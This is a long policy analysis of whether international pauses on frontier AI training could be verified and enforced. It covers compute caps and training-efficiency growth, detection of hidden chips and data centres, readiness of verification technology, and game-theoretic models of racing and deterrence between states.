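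Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in the Indian newspaper Mint that such a pause is "both feasible and sustainable". They said that it could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training efficiency improves, and that these improvements could make cheating easier to hide. The condition they state is demanding. With 100,000 hidden chips and the other inputs as before, a pause lasts ten years only if g is less than about 1.55, which is below the interval that Ho and colleagues found.

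Fithian's case for verification starts from how large a violation would have to be. He told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, and that it would be very hard to do that while pretending to use the chips for something else. He added that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. The argument is strong at the start of a pause but gets weaker every year, at a rate that depends on g. If a covert project had the same four to six months to train a system that would take 100 times as much compute as Astra with today's methods, it would need about 170,000 chips after ten years at g = 1.5, but only about 170 at g = 3.

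The formula leaves out one advantage of the plan. Once factories stop making training-capable chips, nobody can replace hidden ones that break. If a fifth of the remaining hidden chips failed each year, roughly the rate one of Plan A's critics expected, the cap in the example would hold for 24 years instead of 10.8 at g = 1.5, and for five years instead of four at g = 3. Wear therefore helps a lot only if training efficiency rises slowly.

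The hardwired pause might itself reduce g by depriving researchers of training chips. But Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where people could use such chips for declared, transparent research. Preserves would make the pause easier to accept, and their openness would let each side see what the other was learning, but it would also let a covert project learn the same things. Whether a preserve shortens the pause depends on what its rules allow people to study.

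### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's proposal makes training efficiency a target of the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A number of existing models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. The agreement would also prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

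Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous and because they expect methods to improve before any agreement begins. They say that models trained at the limit when an agreement starts could be much more capable than models trained with the same compute today. Even a limit this low would not stay effective on its own. If efficiency tripled every year, then after about 10.5 years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁹ FLOP today. At 1.5x a year, it would take 28 years. The pause that MIRI wants might have to last for decades, so at the higher rate companies could build the forbidden system during the pause without breaking the compute limit.

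That is why the agreement also restricts research. The coalition would prohibit work that advances frontier AI or undermines verification, drawing on experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. The restrictions are meant to be narrow, but could later cover other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. MIRI's proposal is meant to make g in the formula smaller, while the hardwired pause mostly relies on g being small enough.

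Scher and colleagues set out the key assumptions that separate their plan from others, and some bear directly on g. They assume that progress in the current paradigm comes from large numbers of specialised chips and from better algorithms, so governments have to restrain both. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if it began today, but warn that advances in AI or changes in how people develop it could make it less effective. Their judgement applies to the time of writing, so a reader in 2028 would have to check it again.

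Verifying that nobody is doing forbidden research is much harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers monitoring what people do on declared chips, but concedes that this can't rule out secret data centres where researchers improve algorithms and then use them. Software could also scan the requests people send to AI models for signs of forbidden research. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident in the result only if they monitored virtually all the relevant clusters. A research ban would probably still lower g, since most researchers obey the law and many would move to other work. However, it would lower g least for a government that had decided to cheat, and the formula depends on that government's g.

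### Compute used when models run

Both proposals, like the formula, focus on training compute. A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times, or by connecting it to tools and a memory. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed existing rules and found that they typically make no assumptions about these later improvements. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Britain is developing a voluntary code. According to Ansari, none of the three addresses inference.

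According to Ansari, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ FLOP in a model that uses more inference to compensate. If the same hundredfold saving applied to the forbidden system in the example, C would fall from 10²⁹ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The hidden chips could then train it in under ten months with today's methods, and the cap would not hold at any value of g.

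The hundredfold figure is an illustration, though, and the covert project would have to run the model on the same hidden chips, with each answer taking much more computing. It could get a few excellent answers but perhaps not a workforce of thousands of AI researchers. Ansari's example still shows that a cap on training compute can fail in a way that estimates of training efficiency don't include. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists developments that could weaken governments' ability to restrain AI. It puts new paradigms and inference scaling in its "Almost Impossible" category but rates distributed training (spreading a run across many sites) as only "Difficult".

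The effect on governance depends on what developers use the extra inference compute for. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes inference that improves a model's answers for outside users from inference that a company uses internally in a more complex training programme, where a model's output helps train its successor. A rule that counts only conventional training compute could miss much of the compute used to train that successor.

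Ansari asks what governments could do at this stage instead, and classifies 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference, rating the readiness of each from 1 (currently deployable) to 4 (speculative). A second rater checked seven of them, agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Fifteen of the 20 rest on technology that commercial providers already use, but the rating means only that the technology exists. Ansari found that it works when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. They may help a government regulate its own companies, but a treaty between rivals needs protection against such a state.

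Inference is also what both proposals let people continue. The hardwired pause would involve making large numbers of chips for it, and MIRI's agreement preserves access to current AI. Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips could be set to run only approved models that had passed some safety standard. That would be enough only if a model that is safe when tested is still safe years later, when people can give it far more computing power and better tools.

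## Can the studies assume that cheating would be detected?

The analyst in the invented licence example assumed that somebody would notice an illegal training run within four years, without working out who or how. Real proposals for AI agreements are much more detailed, with inspections, satellite images, chip registries and protection for whistleblowers. But a list of measures doesn't show that they would catch a cheat, and a measure that works today may fail once cheating takes fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, sorts the measures in eight proposals by purpose and estimates when each kind would stop working.

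### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control every group of chips large enough to break the agreement. Inspectors must therefore keep monitored chips compliant, track new chips into monitored facilities, and find existing chips that are hidden.

To keep monitored chips compliant, inspectors would work inside data centres, watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the company's reports. They would switch off any chips whose activity they still could not identify. Because they would monitor each chip individually, keeping the chips compliant would get little harder if a violation took fewer chips, although the cost would rise as more people became able to cheat.

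Tracking new chips is possible because so few companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory whose chips the inspectors could not follow.

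*How to Catch a GPU* treats both sets of measures as technically sufficient. For monitored chips, it takes that judgement from MIRI's draft agreement, so the two are not independent evidence. The drastic last resort in both is to shut down the data centres or stop making chips. That would work, but governments that had signed an agreement to keep using AI might refuse.

Switching off a facility works as a last resort only if someone knows the facility exists, so it can't make up for a failure to find hidden chips. If chip tracking works, no new chips can reach hidden facilities after the agreement begins, and inspectors need to search only once, at the start. Two of the eight proposals include no measure for this search, and the eight together focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

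### Where the search breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten define an enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure such as facility size, at which a policy stops being effective at its task. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures on existing chips from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Plan A's covert project, with 500,000 H100e,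 is below that bound.

A chip's owner can also be known when its location is not. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, gives locations for only 15% of the 20.2 million. It covers only sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so a thorough government search would find more.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100e. A data centre of that size has cooling equipment that few similar buildings need, but the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like ordinary commercial premises. There are also many more small ones to check. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW (enough for about 100 H100e).

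The 10 MW figure rests on a single open analysis, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. This shows that detection at 10 MW is possible, but four misses are too few to show that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones. However, the figure applies to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

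Whether this matters depends on what an agreement forbids. At the rate used for the licence rule, 10,000 H100e would need about eight years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in two of the eight proposals. They would need 29 days for 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit in another, and about three days for 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. If detection depends on satellites, a study can fairly safely assume today that a breach of the highest limit would be detected, but not a breach of the lowest. The eight years would shrink as training became more efficient, and if a limit is set low to allow for that, as MIRI's is, inspectors have to find much smaller sites.

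In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of MIRI recommend tracking chips instead of hoping to find secret data centres. They think a search might be effective if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered, but they would not rely on it. Tracking works well for future chips, but they concede that the first count of chips already sold could be quite difficult, because millions exist and, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. The number of hidden chips at the start of an agreement therefore depends partly on how soon governments begin counting.

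### Obstacles outside the technical estimate

*How to Catch a GPU* covers only technical feasibility. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which they leave out, may cause trouble before the technical limits do. They assume that governments carry out all three tasks successfully, and do not examine how the US and China would check each other's domestic enforcement or what would happen after somebody detects a violation.

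A country can photograph another from space without permission, but it needs access to the other country's airspace to fly over it, and help from that country's electricity companies to inspect their records. Using several of these methods together raises the chance of finding a facility, but a study that combines all their detection rates assumes a good deal of cooperation from the government suspected of cheating.

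### Starting from pessimistic assumptions

Another way to deal with uncertain assumptions is to choose bad values on purpose. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, did this with four:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so rules have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.
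- Training efficiency may rise rapidly.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail, so inspectors will need ways to check it without learning the secrets.

If a verification method works under these conditions, it will probably work under easier ones. A reader who accepts this argument doesn't have to decide how fast algorithms will improve, which helps a lot because estimates vary widely.

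Studies can still assume detection for quite a few kinds of agreement. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. States could also verify transfers of chips or of knowledge about AI risks, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They would have to install purpose-built verification devices in data centres and build a data centre, checked by both sides, where they could test confidential material without revealing it. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies as "no" today and "maybe" after the same five years. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons remain very hard to verify, because the devices move around and armies are unwilling to expose them.

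The pessimism applies only to the difficulty of the job. Five years of serious effort by governments is taken as given, which is optimistic. If the effort began now, it would end in late 2031, more than a year and a half after the pause in Plan A takes effect. The assumption about small data centres also makes the search for hidden chips more important. If many small sites can together train a large model, inspectors need to know about all of them, and satellites miss small sites. Harack and colleagues give good reason to think that states could verify what declared data centres do, but the favourable verdict on a whole agreement still depends on a nearly complete count of chips.

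### What existing policies take for granted

Policies that governments have already adopted depend on similar assumptions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines their undemonstrated assumptions about technology. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP assumes that somebody can reliably measure or report training compute, and that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones and will continue to. The revoked American order assumed that cloud companies could identify the relevant training runs and report them. Britain's voluntary testing assumes that developers will keep volunteering. All three policies rely on companies' own reports of their compute, and none of the three governments has set up an independent technical check.

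Export controls assume that officials can verify who is using a chip after its sale and notice when somebody diverts it through a third country, but the controls themselves provide no way to do either. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s have been smuggled, which gives some idea of the scale of the problem.

Treaty proposals assume more advanced technology, such as counters inside chips that record how many FLOP the chips perform, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, or switches that disable a chip remotely. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms (a separate list from the 20 for inference) on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product, "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

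Domestic regulators can mostly rely on the first two levels, for example by using cloud companies' billing records. Most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty between rivals require R&D. The main exception is physical inspection, which would be useful for a treaty and could start now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

The ratings are Ansari's alone, based on a reading of the literature, and they depend on who is trying to cheat. In one case, software distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy when users cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such software against users trying to fool it, so Ansari rates it as deployable only where users cooperate.

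False alarms also matter. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training. If a method wrongly flagged 5% of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, inspectors would have 500 to 1,500 innocent sites to visit, many of them in countries that would resent the visit. A study that assumes a high detection rate should also state how many false alarms would be acceptable.

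### How ready is the technology?

Two surveys from MIRI rate some of the same mechanisms as Ansari. Scher and Thiergart rate each mechanism's feasibility and estimate how long it would take to design and put in place. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate technological readiness. The table compares these ratings with Ansari's, though the three sources define some of the mechanisms slightly differently.

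| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | High, under 1 year | High | Currently deployable |
| Chips that report their own location | High, 2–4 years | Low | Near-term in software; requires R&D if it must resist tampering |
| Secure hardware that monitors or limits a chip's work | Medium, 2–5 years | Low | Requires R&D |
| Inference-only chips | Medium, 1–4 years | Medium | Not rated |

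The surveys agree about inspection but disagree about chips that report their location, even though Aaron Scher co-wrote both MIRI surveys. The disagreement is mostly about what "ready" means. Scher and Thiergart give a high rating when they know of no major technological hurdle, even if the work would take years. Barnett and colleagues give a low rating when a mechanism lacks a functional prototype or important aspects of it are still undefined. Ansari's split rating suggests that the basic method is fairly close to ready, but that a version that could withstand a determined government is not. A scenario that cites one of these ratings without its definition could make the same technology look nearly finished or barely started.

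Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of 35 interventions: 15 high, 12 medium and eight low. They compare these ratings with five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI development, and find that most of the plans rely on something with low readiness. A ban on making new AI chips looks better than most by this standard, because rival states can see whether a factory is operating. The ban would not affect existing chips, so its supporters still have to explain how to find them or why they can be left alone.

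The hardwired pause relies on the chips in the last row of the table, which would run AI models but not train them. Existing inference chips are not limited enough, and Scher and Thiergart expect that developing and testing new ones would take at least two years, with more time for mass production. They also warn that making a chip useless for training, even to a capable government, may prove extremely difficult or effectively impossible. The proposal's feasibility therefore depends on an engineering result that nobody has yet demonstrated against such a government.

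Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about simple methods. One is to divide a data centre's chips into small groups, perhaps 128 each, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that groups exchange to train a model together. Inspectors could check the equipment with visits and cameras, without seeing any code.

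Because of such methods, they conclude that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if verification had to start very soon. They also report that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research first. Both can be true because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, a government could let foreign inspectors into its data centres instead of waiting for a secure chip. But their estimates assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Anyone who quotes the conclusion without the political assumption makes a claim about determined governments sound as if it applies to governments in general.

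Detection also depends on when the technology would be ready. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Governments can insist on such features only while a few companies dominate advanced chipmaking, and Ansari suggests that this leverage could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. When Plan A expresses confidence in new verification technology, it is referring to 2040. Its pause begins in 2030, when inspectors would probably have to rely mainly on visits, cameras and informants.

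### Can several weak methods make a strong one?

No single detection method needs to be reliable if several work together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use attached devices that record either the data passing between chips or physical measurements such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it offers less reassurance about smaller ones.

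Each layer could verify compliance by itself if it were fully developed. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get around the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear. For example, how well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the project.

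Verifying limits on AI research would also have to rely heavily on people, since research may leave fewer traces in hardware than a large training run does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 candidate mechanisms, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and others may prove undesirable.

If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of exposing a covert project (an invented figure), and the chances were independent, at least one layer would expose it 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). The three that rely on people would do so 66% of the time. These are good results from weak methods, but they depend on independence. If the same circumstances defeated every layer at once, the chance of exposure with all six would still be 30%.

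Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, which is reasonable for some failures, since a fault in a chip doesn't affect whether an employee reports a violation. But the size of a project affects several layers at once. A smaller project has fewer staff who might talk, leaves fewer records for intelligence agencies to find, and is harder to see from space. So as violations come to require fewer chips, the chance of detection could fall faster than an analyst would expect from looking at each method separately.

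## Would detection be enough to deter cheating?

A government may cheat even if it expects its rival to find out, as long as it gains more from cheating than it loses from being discovered. The verification studies estimate the chance of discovery. Whether that chance is high enough to deter cheating depends on the size of the gain, the rival's response, and how much time is left for that response to hurt.

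RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, examines this question with a game-theoretic model of two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. In the first stage, each state decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy already requires. In each period of the second stage, until AGI arrives, each state complies with the agreement, races openly or cheats in secret. Neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

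| Quantity | Do the states choose it? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | Yes, in the first stage | Whether a state can prove that it is complying |
| Complying, racing or cheating | Yes, in every period | Whether restraint lasts |
| Cost of being transparent | No | Whether both states build enough oversight |
| Fear of a catastrophe that would hurt the cheat too | No | How far a state deters itself |
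| How near AGI seems | No | How much time is left to punish a cheat |

Many verification studies examine what inspectors could detect if governments cooperated. Sytsma and Moon treat part of that cooperation as a choice, with each state deciding whether to create the chip registries, licences, audits and incident reports that inspectors would rely on. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that they are complying, even if it wants to. Even when both states would prefer restraint, an agreement can also fail because one doubts that the other will ever become transparent.

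According to Sytsma and Moon, the state that finds transparency more costly determines whether restraint is feasible. Averaging the two countries' costs could therefore give the wrong answer. Sytsma and Moon suggest that a state could lower its rival's cost with technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms, so policy might be able to change this cost even though neither player chooses it in the game.

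### A simplified deterrence calculation

A textbook repeated game, much simpler than RAND's, shows how detection and time together affect deterrence. Two states have agreed to hold back, and each year of restraint is worth V more to each of them than a year of open racing. One state considers cheating once for a gain of G. Its rival notices with probability q. If the rival notices, it abandons the agreement for good, and the cheat loses V in every later year.

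Later years count for less, for two reasons. Governments prefer benefits sooner, which the discount factor d represents, and AGI may arrive first and end the game, with probability a each year. Next year's restraint is therefore worth b × V today, where b = d × (1 − a). The year after is worth b² × V, and so on. The whole series adds up to b × V / (1 − b), so cheating is not worthwhile if:

G ≤ q × b × V / (1 − b)

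Suppose that the gain from cheating (G) and the value of each year of restraint (V) are both 1, and that the yearly discount factor (d) is 0.95. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, b is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and future restraint is worth 5.9, so a 17% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the yearly chance is 50%, future restraint is worth only 0.9, which is less than the gain from cheating, so even certain detection is not enough. Certain detection stops being enough when the yearly chance of AGI (a) exceeds about 47%.

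| Yearly chance that AGI arrives | Value of future restraint | Detection needed if G = 1 | Detection needed if G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3 | 11% | 32% |
| 10% | 5.9 | 17% | 51% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 40% | Impossible |
| 40% | 1.3 | 75% | Impossible |
| 50% | 0.9 | Impossible | Impossible |

The same verification system can therefore be good enough in one year and too weak in another. The six hypothetical detection layers had only a 30% chance of exposing a covert project if they always succeeded or failed together. With G at 1, even that is enough to deter cheating when AGI has a 10% yearly chance of arriving, but not when the yearly chance is 25%.

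Holding G fixed probably overstates how well the agreement deters cheating. If a state cheats mainly to improve its chance of reaching AGI first, it gains more from cheating when AGI is more likely to arrive soon. Suppose G is 10 × a, so that it is still 1 when a is 10%. The break-even value of a then falls from 47% to just under 25%.

The calculation also assumes that a period, the time between the cheating and the rival's response, lasts a year. If the rival could notice and respond within a month, a 77% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating even with a 50% yearly chance of AGI, whereas no chance of detection was enough with a one-year period. If the response instead came four years later than the calculation assumes, as it could in the licence example, the required chance of detection would rise from 17% to 32% when a is 10%. When a is 25%, even certain detection would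 come too late to deter cheating.

Sytsma and Moon conclude that fear partly deters a state from cheating if the state expects to share in any catastrophe that results. Suppose that cheating adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and that the state considers the catastrophe as bad as losing 50 years of restraint. Its expected loss is then equivalent to half a year of restraint, which halves both the net gain from cheating and the chance of detection required to deter it. But Sytsma and Moon find that fear is not enough to stop a state that cheats purely to get to AGI first, so deterring that kind of cheating requires detection.

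Sytsma and Moon suggest that when AGI seems imminent, only penalties tied to what happens after it arrives may still work. If a cheat also expected to lose something worth 1 in present value after AGI arrived, a 53% chance of detection would be enough at a = 50%. One possibility is an agreement to share AGI's benefits that excludes any state caught cheating, though it is hard to see who would enforce this against a state that had cheated and won. Sytsma and Moon recommend developing such penalties early, while the threat of ordinary punishment can still reinforce them.

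The simplified calculation also assumes that the rival never mistakes compliance for cheating. If there were a 5% chance each year that a false alarm would end the agreement, a state would have less reason to comply, because it might lose the agreement anyway. At a = 10%, the required chance of detection would rise from 17% to 27%.

The rival also might not carry out the punishment. It too would lose V every year by ending the agreement, so both states might prefer to forgive a violation and continue. A state that expects forgiveness has little reason to comply. If the rival would end the agreement after only half of the violations it detects, a 40% chance of detection deters no better than a 20% chance with certain punishment.

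An article in War on the Rocks describes a regime in which the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access where something looked wrong. Agreed consequences make a breach harder to ignore, although a government can still decide not to apply them. The article warns that verification cannot create a mutual interest in restraint, and says its own analysis assumes an acceptable bargain exists. In the calculation, V therefore has to be positive for both states. If one of them prefers an open race, V is negative for that state and better detection can't help.

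### What earlier race models hold fixed

Earlier models concentrate on why states race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, with no agreement to break. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

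A further parameter, e, measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and there are n teams, each team chooses s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving e cuts the two-team risk from 50% to zero, so the result depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

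Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams know each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. When the leading team can see that the other is close behind, it cuts safety to stay ahead.

This seems to count against the transparency that Sytsma and Moon recommend, but the two models involve different information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while parties to an agreement need to know whether their rivals are complying. A visit to a data centre could reveal both. RAND recommends verification methods that don't expose sensitive information, such as trusted hardware, because they make it easier for a state to prove compliance. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests another reason to use them, which is that they could confirm compliance without revealing capability.

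*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents an earlier RAND model in which two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

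A country that accelerates alone raises its expected reward by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain is greater than the catastrophe cost, c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is greater, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a mutual race, because a country gains nothing by holding back when its rival has already created the danger. For example, if A − B is 8 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so a catastrophe cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 produces a problem of trust.

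Abraham and colleagues then add time. In each round AGI arrives with some probability, written here as a to match the calculation above. If it doesn't arrive, the countries receive an interim return on their investment: C if both hold back, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If both countries commit to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when:

(a / (1 − a)) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

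Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Their formula supports this when the reward for racing is greater than the cost of catastrophe, but the effect can reverse when the cost is greater. Suppose the reward is again 2. If the cost of catastrophe, c, is 1 and holding back earns 1 more per round than accelerating alone, restraint is stable only when the chance of AGI in each round, a, is below 50%. If c is 3 and accelerating alone earns 1 more per round, restraint is stable only when a is above 50%. In the second case, countries are tempted by what they can earn from racing before AGI arrives, and a high chance of AGI gives them less time to earn it before a possible catastrophe. So researchers who assume that a deal must get harder as AGI approaches also assume that the states care more about winning than about catastrophe.

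In another version, the countries can respond to earlier rounds. Both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. This assumes that each country sees what the other did in the previous round, which is equivalent to setting q to 1. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that punishment works only if countries can detect a violation. They also list other limits, including the fixed chance of AGI in each round and the assumption that both countries see the risks and rewards the same way. Moon worked on both RAND models, and the newer one drops the assumption that states can observe each other's compliance.

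Han and colleagues (2021), cited by Abraham and colleagues, study how rewards, punishments and sanctions between competitors can promote cooperation in a race. They use evolutionary models, in which players copy strategies that have worked well for others. The modeller no longer has to assume that everyone calculates perfectly, but still has to assume something about how players learn.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, concentrate on how bad a loss of control would be. Their preprint, which is not peer reviewed, models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. Its main variables are the gap in capability between the states, how much of the prize goes to the winner, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. These produce four kinds of outcome:

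- If the feared cost is high enough, both states pause.
- If it is low, both race, especially when they are nearly level.
- In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- A leader may also pause while a laggard races, because the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking.

So a moratorium can be in both states' interests, contrary to a common objection. But Roussel and colleagues fix the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, and the result is sensitive to that number. As a rough illustration, take two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, where a safe win is worth 1. Each has a 50% chance of a safe win if both pause, and racing alone raises a state's chance of winning to 90%. With a 15% risk, a state prefers to race unless the harm it would suffer from a catastrophe is more than about twice the value of winning. With a 5% risk, that threshold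 rises to about eight times the value of winning.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on expert surveys, and the figure depends on what counts as a catastrophe. They say median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5%, while their figure also covers outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. The estimate of harm should therefore be an average over all these outcomes. Combining the 15% risk with the harm from extinction alone would make pausing look more attractive than it should.

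Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters from experts and opinion polls. In a 2023 YouGov poll, for example, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. The polls and letters are evidence of what the public and experts think, but the players in the model are governments. Roussel and colleagues mention in a footnote that a lack of verification could also make a moratorium infeasible. Their main result therefore concerns whether states would want a moratorium and leaves open whether they could rely on one.

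### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In most of these models, a party caught cheating loses the benefits of future cooperation, which is a weak punishment if AGI is about to arrive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a faster punishment, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI before it succeeds. The paper compares this to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

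The possible attacks range from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. The threat of attack may be enough to deter a rival from pursuing provocative projects.

The threat has to be very reliable if sabotage only takes away what the cheat hoped to gain. Suppose a state can attempt a project at a cost of 1 to win a prize worth 10. If an attack would stop the project but do no other damage, the state will still try unless its chance of failure is above 90%. For the attack to succeed, the rival has to see the project in time, decide to attack, and do enough damage. If each of these has a 90% chance, the combined chance is only 73%. If the attack did further harm worth 5 to the cheat,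 a chance of failure above 60% would be enough to deter it. Harsher attacks deter better, but governments are less likely to order them and they could start a war. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off applies to any version of MAIM.

MAIM, like a treaty, depends on each side detecting the other's project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats this as essential, because a MAIM regime is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that Hendrycks and his co-authors underestimate how hard it is to get that visibility. Their framework depends on rivals observing each other's compute, chips and data centres, along with three other stabilising measures: communication and verification between the rivals, effective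 methods of sabotage, and data centres built in rural areas, where an attack would not harm civilians.

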